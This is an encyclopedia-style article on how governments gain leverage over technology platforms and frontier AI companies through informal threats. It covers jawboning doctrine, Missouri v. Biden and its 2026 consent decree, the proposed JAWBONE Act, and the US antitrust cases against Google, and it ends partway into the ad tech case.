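# Government leverage over large technology platforms and frontier AI companies

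## How governments get leverage over technology companies

Leverage is a government's ability to change a company's conduct because the company expects to lose more by refusing than by complying. Governments often use it to change what a technology company does without passing a law or going to court. An official makes it known that new rules will follow unless the company acts, or that a contract, merger approval or market access depends on its answer.

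Governments used threats to get leverage over companies before the internet existed. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy wanted the US steel companies to keep to an earlier agreement and hold their prices down. Lakier (2026) recounts in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that Kennedy threatened them with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts. The companies gave way, but less than a year later they all raised their prices again and kept them up.

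Governments have pressured platforms for longer than other technology companies. Platforms are companies whose services connect many users, sellers, publishers or developers, such as a search engine, an app store or a social network. More recently, governments have begun to pressure frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls "frontier" a moving benchmark because a model qualifies only if it matches or beats the best models of its day.

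### Leverage, regulation and enforcement

Leverage is a government's ability to influence what a company does next by threatening to act against it. It works best when the government never has to carry out the threat. Leverage often applies to one company or a handful, whereas a regulation applies to every company within its scope. It also differs from enforcement, which penalizes past breaches of a rule.

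In practice the three overlap. In 2004 Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, gave a speech telling broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms" of their users, including the freedom to reach the applications of their choice. Although the speech created no rule for companies to breach, the FCC opened an investigation into Madison River Communications, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. According to *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014), the company settled in less than a month and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing or that the FCC had authority over the matter. Courts later found repeatedly that the FCC lacked the power to issue rules of this type.

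Powell's speech was a threat of regulation, meaning a signal from an official that new or stricter rules will follow unless a company changes its conduct. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any statement or action, public or private, by which officials with regulatory power convey that they want a company to behave differently, even if they don't state the consequence. He distinguishes it from a threat of enforcement, in which the official warns of penalties under existing rules.

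Jawboning, which overlaps with both, is informal pressure by officials on a private company, often to change what speech it carries. In Senate testimony, the law scholar Eugene Volokh distinguished jawboning that tries to persuade by argument from jawboning that tries to coerce by hinting at retaliation. Volokh (2025) added that the two are hard to separate in practice, because a polite request from a regulator may carry an implicit "or else". Some authors use the word only for coercion.

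### When a company gives in

A simple model covers most of what follows. A company complies when

C < p × L

where C is the cost of complying, L is the loss the government threatens, and p is the chance that the government carries out the threat and that its action then survives in court.

In a hypothetical case, complying would cost a company $200 million, and refusing would risk a $6 billion loss. If the company puts the probability of that loss at 5%, its expected loss from refusing is $300 million, so it complies. At 2.5%, the expected loss is $150 million, so it refuses. The tipping point is the cost of complying divided by the threatened loss, which here is about 3.3%.

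Even a threat with a 5% chance of taking effect is enough to make this company comply. In real cases, compliance is therefore weak evidence that the government had a good legal case or would have carried out its threat.

Differences in C, what a company loses by complying, explain a good deal about who yields. In 1971 the FCC warned radio stations about songs that seemed to promote drugs, and a few weeks later its staff gave broadcasters a list of 22 titles. Stations across the country dropped them at once. As Lakier points out, a station loses almost nothing by dropping 22 songs but could lose its whole business if it lost its licence. A steel company's revenue depends on the price of steel, so obeying Kennedy was expensive and defiance became worth the risk.

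L can take forms other than a fine, such as a delayed merger. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly pressed the television network ABC over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. The Regulatory Review's *Stewardship or Censorship at the FCC* (2025) notes that ABC and two owners of local stations, Nexstar and Sinclair, all had major deals awaiting federal approval at the time. Nexstar and Sinclair say they took Kimmel off the air for their own reasons. A delayed merger can cost a company far more than any penalty the regulator could lawfully impose for a broadcast.

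The model needs two corrections. First, complying has to make the loss less likely. Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, observes that every threat of this type contains a promise to drop the bill if the company complies. A company that doubts the promise should compare C only with the amount by which complying reduces its expected loss. If complying in the invented example lowers p from 5% to 3%, it saves an expected $120 million, which is less than C, so the company does better to refuse.

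Second, companies can comply only partially. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) modelled firms threatened with stricter disclosure rules and found that they mostly "voluntarily" disclose just enough to prevent regulation. When a threat applies to a whole industry, each firm would also prefer that the others make the concessions, and this free-riding may be one reason self-regulation fails.

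### When a threat is credible

A threat is credible if the company believes the government can and will carry it out. On the simplest view, a government will do so only if it gains more than it loses by acting. Acting can mean losing a supplier, cutting voters off from a popular service, or facing retaliation by another country. Some losses are more gradual. For example, Fortune (2026) described US senators' concern that an opaque government process could make American AI models seem liable to sudden shutdown, which makes Chinese models that customers can download and run themselves more attractive.

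A government may carry out a threat even when doing so leaves it worse off. Halfteck lists prior commitments, reputation and anger among the things that can make a legislator's threat believable. Reputation probably matters most for a government that deals with many companies, because punishing one makes the others think it is more likely to carry out its threats.

A government does not always need a formal power to influence a company. When the White House asked Anthropic in spring 2026 to limit the deployment of its Mythos model, it had no specific authority to block the release, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but it risked worsening its already poor relationship with the government. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* described the same pattern in July 2026. President Trump had not invoked the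 Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and his administration called its own provisions voluntary, but AI companies were under significant pressure to cooperate.

A company can respond with counter-leverage. It can leave the market, go to court, call on its home government, or rely on being hard to replace, and each of these changes a different part of the calculation.

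A company can leave a country, so the most it can lose there (L) is the value of its business in that country. Suppose the company in the invented example values that business at $3 billion. At p = 5%, its expected loss falls to $150 million, so it refuses. Meta made a partial exit when it withdrew news from its services in Canada.

A company can lower p by going to court. Suppose p is 5% because there is a 10% chance that the government acts and a 50% chance that its action survives review. A strong legal challenge that halves the second figure lowers p to 2.5%, which is again low enough for the company to refuse. But the company needs a government action that a court will review. Brito cites warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US. When recipients sued, the agency argued that the dispute was not yet ripe for a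 court to decide, and in some cases it meanwhile advised government purchasers not to deal with the company.

A company is better able to resist a government's threat if it is indispensable or has its home government's support. Both make the threat more harmful for the threatening government to carry out, and so make that government less likely to act at all. Companies can also make threats. *Influence by Intimidation*, a study of business lobbying, found evidence that firms signal their ability to punish a regulator politically. In the cases it describes, regulators abandoned some plans early and withdrew other proposals after publishing them.

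A company can raise C, what it stands to lose by yielding, by publicly promising its customers or staff that it will not yield. It would then lose their trust if it did. *Jawbreaking and Counterboning* (Reid, 2026) proposes raising C by law, through a duty on companies that carry other people's speech to resist unlawful demands. The penalty for giving in, such as the loss of a broadcast licence, would be at least as large as the risk of retaliation for refusing.

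### The levers

Governments have six main ways of creating a loss that a company wants to avoid.

- They can threaten new rules. At congressional hearings in 2017 on election disinformation, Senator Dianne Feinstein told the platforms that they had to do something about it, "or we will".
- They can threaten an antitrust case, which may end in a structural remedy, a court order that makes a company sell or separate part of its business. The milder outcome is a behavioural remedy, which tells the company what it must or must not do while leaving it whole.
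- They can use procurement, the government's buying of goods and services, including the conditions written into the contracts. Whitford (2026), in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, reported in May that the Trump administration was using federal contracts to influence AI developers. A harsher step is a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding under US procurement law that a supplier's product endangers national security and may be excluded. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 ended in one, as the commentator jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, recounts.
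- They can close a market to a company, or set conditions for staying in it. This lever is strongest where the market is large and the company cannot serve it from outside.
- They can impose export controls, legal restrictions on supplying a product or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. The US applied them to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) saw in this a reversal of decades in which Washington had spread American technology abroad as a diplomatic tool.
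- They can press on a chokepoint, a company or resource that others depend on and through which a government can reach them.

An official with little direct power over a distant company can put pressure on the businesses it depends on. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard asking them to stop letting their cards be used to buy ads on Backpage, a website that hosted ads for sex-related services. They complied. Each card company lost the fees from one website, while Backpage lost its means of being paid. A federal appeals court found in 2015 that the letters probably violated the First Amendment, which bars officials from coercing companies into suppressing speech. The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank, argued that officials can achieve nearly anything legislation can by pressing "the right middlemen". More recently, *Censorship-by-Proxy*,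 a paper from the law and economics research centre ICLE, criticised the Trump administration for pressing advertisers, fact-checkers and payment networks in this way.

### The dispute over governing by threat

Legal scholars disagree about whether governments should use informal threats at all. *Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) is the best-known defence. Wu argued that when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, a binding rule will probably be a bad one, and it will last. If the regulator does nothing, the industry sets its habits without any public say. He argued that a regulator can make a threat quickly and take it back. Wu limited the argument to periods of "high uncertainty" and thought informal methods were much harder to justify in settled industries.

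Brito replied that this is a false choice, because a regulator short of facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or use emergency rulemaking. He also argued that an official who cannot foresee an industry well enough to write a rule for it cannot foresee it well enough to threaten it either. Threats are pointless if companies can safely ignore them, and if companies can't, mistaken threats do real damage. His example was the maker of Buckyballs, a magnetic desk toy, which he said threats from the US product safety regulator drove out of business. He admitted that this was one anecdote, and the regulator had a real worry, since children were swallowing the magnets. Brito agreed with Wu that threats are fast and flexible, but denied that this outweighs the loss of predictable rules.

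Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, examines what happens to regulatory threats over time. The FDA dealt with early computerised medical devices through informal warnings but never issued binding rules, and its policy became outdated during a computer revolution. The FCC also began its internet policy with threats but soon turned them into regulation. Cortez concludes that a threat is tolerable as a short step towards a binding rule. Wu treats the FCC's policy as a model, Cortez as a qualified success, and Brito as a warning. All three agree on most of the facts but disagree over whether a regulator may act first and establish its authority later.

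Halfteck saw both benefits and harms in threats of legislation, though he is usually counted among their defenders. In a 2006 working paper built on ten case studies, he found that such threats draw useful information out of companies and make bargaining easier, but also let a single legislator bypass colleagues' votes, the president's veto and review by the courts. He concluded that in the long run the harms outweigh the benefits everywhere, so the best domain for such threats is an "empty set". Álvarez Ugarte, citing the version published in 2008, lists him with those who see advantages.

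In *Against Jawboning*, Bambauer objects on constitutional grounds to officials threatening internet companies at or beyond the edge of their legal authority. He considers such pressure least legitimate where the constitution most tightly limits what the government could do openly. In *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* (2024), he later proposed that courts examine the threat itself, the official's authority to make it, and the official's power to carry it out.

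*Jawboning and lawboning*, an essay from CELE, a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires, draws on the literature to describe three ways a government can compel people without authority. An official may bluff, as a Rhode Island commission did when it threatened booksellers with prosecutions it had no power to bring. An official may also use a real power for the wrong purpose, which the essay calls blackmail, as when Mississippi's attorney general, seeking the removal of copyrighted material, threatened to prosecute Google over drug sales and trafficking. Or the company may depend on the government in so many ways that no threat is necessary. Bluff and blackmail are easy to condemn, but this third case is much harder to judge because governments and companies also need to cooperate on ordinary things.

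Álvarez Ugarte sets aside whether government threats are legitimate and asks which ones outsiders can see. He classifies threats as public or private and as formal or informal. A legislative hearing is public and formal, so anyone can study it. An angry email to a company's lobbyist is private and informal, and it normally stays hidden unless a lawsuit reveals it. A lawsuit over federal pressure on social media companies revealed communications of this kind. Álvarez Ugarte coded 92 events from 2021 in a judge's account of that pressure. Of these, 67 were emails, calls or meetings, and only 23 were public announcements. Critics have called the judge's account flawed, and one case cannot establish a general ratio. But if the pattern is typical, the public record of any dispute over leverage omits most of the bargaining. He proposes a modest remedy, which is to require officials to keep records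 of their communications with companies and disclose them regularly.

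## Federal pressure on social media companies

Most of what outsiders know about such private contacts comes from one lawsuit, Missouri v. Biden. In 2022, Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials, claiming the officials had pressured platforms into suppressing lawful posts about Covid-19 and elections. The case lasted almost four years and reached the Supreme Court before returning to the lower courts, but no court made a final decision on whether the pressure was legal.

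### What officials asked for in 2021

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) describes how several federal agencies communicated with social media platforms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent the platforms examples of false health claims, and they often asked it to check other claims. The FBI warned them about foreign influence campaigns. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded reports of false election posts, usually with a note that a company's response would not affect how CISA treated it.

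From early 2021, White House digital strategy director Rob Flaherty and pandemic adviser Andy Slavitt bluntly questioned Facebook, and to a lesser extent Twitter and YouTube, about posts that discouraged vaccination. They wanted figures on how far such posts spread and pushed the platforms to remove more of them or show them to fewer people. In March, Slavitt told Facebook that "internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it".

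Other officials hinted in public at what those options might be. In May the press secretary, Jen Psaki, called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and added that President Biden supported a robust antitrust programme. On 16 July Biden said that the platforms were "killing people". Four days later his communications director said the White House was reviewing Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. None of these statements tied a specific penalty to a specific post. The government later argued that Psaki had meant to defend users against censorship by the platforms. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in Murthy, read her remark as a threat. His reading is more natural because, as he pointed out, her next sentence called for more to be done to keep "life-threatening" information from the public.

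Facebook gave way on several points. In March it promised to remove groups and pages that disproportionately promoted sensational content about vaccines, although it told the White House that such stories from users were often true. Within weeks of Biden's remark, it began reducing pages' reach more readily and stopped recommending pages linked to accounts it had removed. A Facebook executive explained that the company had taken down posts suggesting the virus leaked from a laboratory because it was under pressure "from the administration and others". This statement is some of the clearest evidence that pressure changed a rule, though even in this case the government was not the only source of pressure.

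Facebook also refused requests. It left up a video in which the television host Tucker Carlson questioned the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and told the White House that the video broke no rule but that Facebook would limit its spread. Flaherty replied that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". When Slavitt complained about a meme suggesting that the vaccines might cause harm, a Facebook executive told him that removing it would be a significant incursion into free expression. Lakier judges the Covid campaign less effective than earlier ones, such as those in the 1950s, when booksellers and cinemas complied almost completely with requests from police and prosecutors.

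The platforms had their own reasons to act. Facebook was deleting false claims about Covid cures in January 2020, a year before Biden took office, and it widened its rules in early February 2021, before his staff made contact. In a letter to the House Judiciary Committee in August 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that senior officials had pressured his company for months to take down Covid content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not objecting more openly, but said the decisions to remove content had been Facebook's own. The letter is useful evidence, but Zuckerberg had a stake in the matter. The Republican-led committee had been investigating such pressure, and a presidential election was less than three months away.

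Such pressure long predates the pandemic. Two former members of Facebook's policy team, writing for the Knight Institute (2023), called it incessant. A Senate office told one of them that it wanted to stop campaigns from using their own voter data to target advertisements on Facebook. The office knew the Senate would never pass a ban, so it planned to press the companies instead. Facebook kept the tool but sharply cut the targeting options for political advertisers. The two former employees could not fully separate what the company did because of government threats from what it did because of public anger.

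### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a platform may remove almost any content. The hard legal question is when pressure from officials turns a company's choice to remove content into government censorship.

The Supreme Court first distinguished advice from coercion in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission whose duties included educating the public about printed matter that tended to corrupt the young. The commission sent distributors lists of objectionable books and said it was only advising them of their legal rights. It could not punish anyone itself, but it could recommend prosecutions, and its notices read almost like orders. The Court ruled against the commission 8–1 (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan*), concluding that the distributor who obeyed the notices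 had not acted voluntarily.

The Court returned to the question in NRA v. Vullo, decided unanimously in May 2024. Maria Vullo was New York's insurance and banking regulator, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) sold its members insurance through companies she supervised. Some of these policies broke state law. According to the opinion (FindLaw, 2024), the NRA alleged that after the Parkland school shooting, Vullo told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's cut ties with the NRA and later paid a $5 million fine.

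The Court held that an official may forcefully criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but may not do anything that people could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts look mainly at the official's authority, what she said, and how the company reacted. An offer of leniency can count as much as a threat. The illegality of the NRA insurance policies was not a defence.

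Lower courts had disagreed widely before this. In one case Lakier describes, a California judge dismissed a claim that Congressman Adam Schiff and others had coerced YouTube by threatening its Section 230 protection, reasoning that no individual member of Congress had legal control over the company. At the other extreme, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard Missouri v. Biden, treated even polite FBI requests as coercive because of the agency's power. It also faulted the CDC for giving advice that platforms then relied on, even though the CDC had made no threat. Lakier reads Vullo as a categorical rule against using informal threats or promises to get around the First Amendment, however mild they are and whether or not they work. She concedes that lower courts may miss this, since the justices did not expressly reject the narrower decisions.

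The NRA gained little from its victory. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) reports that an appeals court then granted Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law they broke was already clearly established. The court reasoned that the link between enforcing the law against an insurer and harming the NRA's speech was too remote. On 23 February 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review this ruling, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

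### Why the Murthy plaintiffs lost

Four weeks after Vullo, the Court threw out the order that lower courts had issued against the Biden officials. The 6–3 majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not apply the coercion test. To have standing, which is required before a federal court can hear a case, the plaintiffs needed an injury that they could trace to the officials and that a court order would probably remedy.

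The plaintiffs wanted an order governing future conduct, so past removals mattered only as a guide to what would happen next. Even for past removals, the U.S. Supreme Court required each plaintiff to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on it. One doctor complained of restrictions on LinkedIn, but there was no evidence that the White House had ever contacted LinkedIn.

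Of the plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri, Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against mask and vaccine mandates, came closest to establishing standing to sue. Facebook deleted one of her groups in July 2021. Three months earlier, a White House official had suggested that Facebook stop recommending health groups, which Facebook said it had already done, but had not suggested deleting them. Facebook had also begun limiting the reach of her pages in October 2020, before Biden's election. By the time she sued, in August 2022, White House contacts about Covid had become infrequent, and Facebook was free to keep its rules regardless of any court order against the officials.

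A hypothetical example shows why this standard is hard to meet. Suppose a platform would have removed 40 of 100 posts about vaccines anyway, and government pressure raises the number to 60. The pressure caused a third of the removals, but each of the 60 users can show only a one-in-three chance that it caused theirs, so none can show that pressure was the probable cause.

Alito, joined by two other justices, thought it was enough that the pressure would predictably lead to the removal of posts like Hines's. He noted that in 2019 the Court had let New York challenge a census question without identifying which households the question would deter from answering. He also argued that threats can remain effective after officials stop repeating them. The majority replied that the evidence in the census case had clearly tied the question to lower response rates, while Facebook had been restricting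 posts like Hines's before the White House got involved. The majority is more persuasive on the facts of Hines's own removals. Alito's point about lasting threats is harder to answer, because officials have no reason to repeat a threat to a company that has already changed its rules under pressure.

A company that sued would not have to trace a removal to government pressure, because the threat itself interferes with its editorial choices. But companies rarely sue a regulator who can approve their mergers or investigate them. Users have more reason to sue, but they seldom know what officials said to the company, and Lakier notes that courts dismissed nearly all the recent cases before the plaintiffs could demand documents. Users can seek damages from state officials for past harm, but they have no general right to seek them from federal officials. Against federal officials, they are left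 to seek a court order about future conduct, which Hines failed to get.

### The 2026 consent decree

The Murthy ruling ended only the temporary order, and the lawsuit continued. On 23 March 2026 the Trump administration and the remaining plaintiffs settled it. Their agreement, the *Consent Decree* in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, runs for ten years after the parties sign it and the court approves it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* reports that Judge Terry Doughty signed the decree.

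The decree binds the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA, and their employees and agents. They may not threaten a social media company with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make it remove or reduce protected speech, except as the law authorises. They also may not unilaterally direct or veto its moderation decisions. They may still give companies information and say that posts are wrong, as long as they don't attach a threat.

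The decree covers only the plaintiffs' own content on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. The plaintiffs are Hines, the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty, the website owner Jim Hoft, and the agencies and officials of Missouri and Louisiana acting in their official roles. Two other doctors had left the case because they had taken jobs in the federal health department, one of the defendants.

It omits the White House and the FBI, although the Fifth Circuit found that both had probably coerced platforms. Enforcement is also weak. A plaintiff must give the agency at least 15 business days to fix a violation before going to court, and the judge can then only order the agency to remove or retract a statement and declare it void.

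The decree also does not establish that the Biden administration censored anyone. It opens by quoting an executive order in which President Trump said it did, but the parties agreed that, except where the text explicitly states otherwise, nothing in the decree counts as evidence or as an admission about the facts or the law. But the office of Senator Eric Schmitt, who had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, announced in the press release *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "concludes" that the federal government censored protected speech.

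In *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, DiResta (2026) argues that the government wanted to lose once the administration changed. Both sides wanted a court document that supported the same account of the Biden years, whereas each side in a settlement normally gives something up. She adds that the agencies keep the right to do "what they actually did". That claim goes further than the Supreme Court, which never decided whether anyone had coerced the platforms. DiResta also describes a broader settlement from April 2026, which bars the State Department until 2036 from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress the speech of Americans or US media.

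### Pressure since 2025

The administration that signed these settlements has itself pressed companies over speech. Lakier thinks no earlier administration has threatened private businesses with financial and regulatory harm so aggressively, although many of her examples are universities, law firms and television networks, not platforms. The evidence of a threat varies widely between episodes.

The evidence of a government threat is strongest in FCC chairman Brendan Carr's pressure on ABC over Jimmy Kimmel. *The JAWBONE Act* (Calvert, 2026) quotes Carr warning the broadcasters that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Carr said that either the companies would act on Kimmel or there would be more work for the FCC. He named the person, the conduct he wanted and the agency that would respond, which he led. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, compared the remark to a mafioso's threat against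 a bar. It is less certain that the warning caused the stations to drop the show. The FCC licenses broadcast stations but not social media companies, so Carr could not make the same threat to Facebook.

In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers, from its App Store. Most iPhone users had no other way to install the app. Attorney General Pam Bondi said publicly that the Justice Department had demanded the removal, while Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. Calvert cites two lawsuits, Aaron v. Bondi and Rosado v. Bondi, over government pressure on online businesses to remove apps and posts about ICE sightings. ICEBlock's developer should be able to trace the harm to the government more easily than Hines could, because an official claimed credit for one company's removal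 of one named app. It will be harder to show that the demand carried a threat, because any penalty for refusing has to be inferred.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, pushed in the opposite direction, toward keeping speech up. In February 2025 it invited people to report how platforms had banned them or hidden their posts, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested that the companies might have broken the law. At the time the FTC was preparing for a trial to make Meta, Facebook's parent company, sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC made no demand of any single company in the inquiry, so the threat is again inferred. Lakier believes the rule against informal censorship should in principle also cover pressure to keep speech up.

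The evidence of pressure is thinnest for the payments that platforms made to Trump himself. In 2021 he sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for suspending his accounts after the attack on the Capitol. A judge dismissed the Twitter suit in 2022. All three companies settled in 2025, after Trump had won back the presidency. Meta, Facebook's owner, paid $25 million, X (formerly Twitter) about $10 million and YouTube $24.5 million. No public threat accompanied the settlements, and companies often settle to save time and legal fees. Fear is an especially doubtful explanation for X, whose owner, Elon Musk, was working for the administration when it settled. Still, the sums were trivial for these firms, so even a small risk of retaliation could have justified paying. If Meta thought a hostile president could cost it $10 billion, a 0.25% chance of that loss would have been enough.

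### Proposed remedies

In June 2026 Cruz and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act. As Calvert describes it, the bill would let people sue federal agencies and employees who coerce, or try to coerce, social media companies, broadcasters or providers of AI systems over the content they carry or generate. Plaintiffs could win damages even if the company had ignored the threat. Officials would have to log summaries of certain contacts with these companies, which would appear on a public website. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

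Damages would remove one of the obstacles in Murthy, because a plaintiff seeking money for a past removal does not have to show that another is likely. She would still have to show that government pressure caused the removal. Congress also cannot waive the constitutional requirement of an injury, so a user whose post stayed up might have no case. The right to sue agencies may be more valuable than the right to sue employees, since qualified immunity, which shielded Vullo, protects only individuals.

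Lakier favours disclosure and damages too, but would go further. She suggests that lawmakers could require both companies and officials to disclose such contacts, and that Congress could narrow the discretion that makes agencies like the FCC frightening. Narrowing that discretion would reduce officials' leverage, because an official who cannot easily delay a merger or withhold a licence has less to threaten companies with. But it would also weaken regulators in disputes that have nothing to do with speech, and Congress would have to do it agency by agency.

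The main objection to all such rules is that officials and companies need to talk. The former Facebook employees writing for the Knight Institute recall that poor communication was one of the gaps Russian interference exposed in 2016, and they credit later information-sharing with reducing foreign interference. They also fear that people will avoid awkward but accurate points if every conversation may become public. Elected officials also have a legitimate interest in criticising powerful companies, and voters may expect them to.

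The objection is strong against a ban on contact, or against a rule like the Fifth Circuit's that treats influential advice as censorship, but much weaker against a duty to record contacts. The same two employees want officials to put removal requests in writing and to report yearly to Congress on their contacts with the industry. They also want to separate the officials who share security or health information from those who regulate the companies, so that a CDC doctor could warn Facebook about a false claim without having any power to punish the company. The weakness of a log is that it relies on officials to report their own threats. Companies could fill the gap by publishing the requests they receive, if they were willing to displease the officials who make them.

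## The United States antitrust cases against Google

To break up a company, a government must convince a judge that the company broke the law and then that a forced sale is the right remedy. Officials who pressure a company informally don't have to prove anything, but a breakup case lets the government threaten a far larger loss than a delayed merger. Since 2020, federal agencies have asked courts to make Google sell its Chrome browser and part of its advertising business, and to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. As of early December 2026, no court had ordered any of these sales.

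### What the government must prove

Having a monopoly is legal in the United States, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits gaining or keeping one by improper means. According to the FTC's guide to the law, courts first ask whether the company has monopoly power, a lasting ability to raise prices or exclude competitors. They typically don't find it in a company with less than half the sales in its market. They then ask whether the company got or kept its position through something other than a better product, better management or historical accident. Even then, the company may have a legitimate business reason for conduct that hurt its rivals.

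Judges often take up the remedy in a separate proceeding because it requires evidence about how the market will develop, while liability depends on what the company did, often years earlier. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies in the search case, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that the parties wanted him to predict the future, which was "[n]ot exactly a judge's forte".

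Mehta acknowledged in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that courts should resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour once it has proved a violation. But the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court above him, wants clearer proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly before a judge breaks up a company.

### The search case

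The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, near the end of President Trump's first term. Another 38 states and territories filed a similar suit that December. Google was paying Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others to make its search engine the default on their devices and browsers. It paid more than $26 billion for these defaults in 2021, and an estimated $20 billion to Apple alone in 2022.

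In August 2024, after a trial in autumn 2023, Mehta ruled that the contracts had illegally maintained Google's monopolies in search and in the text ads shown with search results. He found that the contracts were exclusive in practice, though they did not always require exclusivity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief, in Google Search Antitrust* (2025). They also deprived rivals of the user queries that a search engine needs to improve.

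The government asked Mehta to order Google to sell Chrome immediately. It also wanted Google to sell its Android operating system if competition had not recovered after five years, to stop nearly all payments for distribution, and to share data with competitors. Google proposed a three-year ban on exclusive contracts.

Mehta's ruling of 2 September 2025 fell between the government's proposal and Google's. Google may still pay to be the default search engine, but it may not demand exclusivity or make the payments depend on a commitment of more than a year. For six years it must also give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how users interact with results, and supply them with search results and ads while they develop their own.

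Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome for several reasons. Chrome's default setting accounts for 20% of US searches and helps Google dominate, but Google built Chrome itself and the illegal contracts did not cover it. The government had not shown that milder remedies would fail. Google's dominance also owed a lot to the quality of its search engine, so Mehta could not attribute enough of it to illegal conduct to justify a sale. The case covered only the US market, while more than 80% of Chrome's monthly users are elsewhere. He expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky" because Chrome depends heavily on Google's technical systems. The benefit was also uncertain, and the government's own economist estimated that a sale would move 7% of the market to rivals.

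Mehta came closer to banning the payments. He thought the case for a ban was sound, but he worried about the companies that Google pays. Mozilla feared that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business, and Samsung warned that it might have to raise phone prices. A ban might also have helped Google in the short term. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers, so Apple would probably have kept it as the default without payment, saving Google tens of billions of dollars. Google's leverage against the ban came from being hard to replace and from its partners' dependence on its payments, which had also helped keep rivals out.

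### How AI chatbots entered the ruling

No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in spring 2025 presented it as central to the case.

This affected the ruling in two opposite ways. It broadened the order, because Mehta did not want Google to carry its dominance in search over to chatbots. The ban on exclusive contracts therefore covers Google's Gemini app, and AI companies can qualify for Google's data and search results. OpenAI had earlier asked to use Google's search to base ChatGPT's answers on current web pages, and Google had declined. When Mehta entered the final judgment in December 2025, he named OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble requalifying each year. He limited the order to AI products that answer general questions as one of their main functions, because the government's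 definition would also have covered Google Photos and Gmail.

Chatbots also made Mehta more cautious about restricting Google. At the 2023 trial, Microsoft's chief executive called internet search the "biggest no fly zone" in Silicon Valley for investors. By 2025, investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might compete with search. Mehta hoped that Google could no longer outbid such well-funded rivals for default positions, and he did not want to handicap Google in a highly competitive new field.

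The evidence for this hope was mixed. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and its own Gemini app 140 million. Cue said that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years. But the AI summaries in Google's results had increased its US searches by 1.5% to 2%, and Mehta found that no rival had yet taken share from Google in the market it had monopolized. He said he would reconsider a payment ban if the other remedies failed to restore competition.

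Critics think he was wrong, and *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the opposite of what he expected has happened. *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business but spares it from* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 45% in the year after the ruling, adding $1.3 trillion to its value. The rise suggests that investors did not fear the remedies. It is weaker evidence about competition in search, because investors were also betting on Google's AI business.

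### The advertising technology case

The Justice Department under President Biden filed the second case in January 2023, together with eight states. It concerned Google's tools for placing ads on other companies' websites. A publisher such as a newspaper uses an ad server to choose which ad fills a space, and an exchange runs the auction in which advertisers bid for it. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. AdX takes roughly a fifth of what advertisers pay through it.

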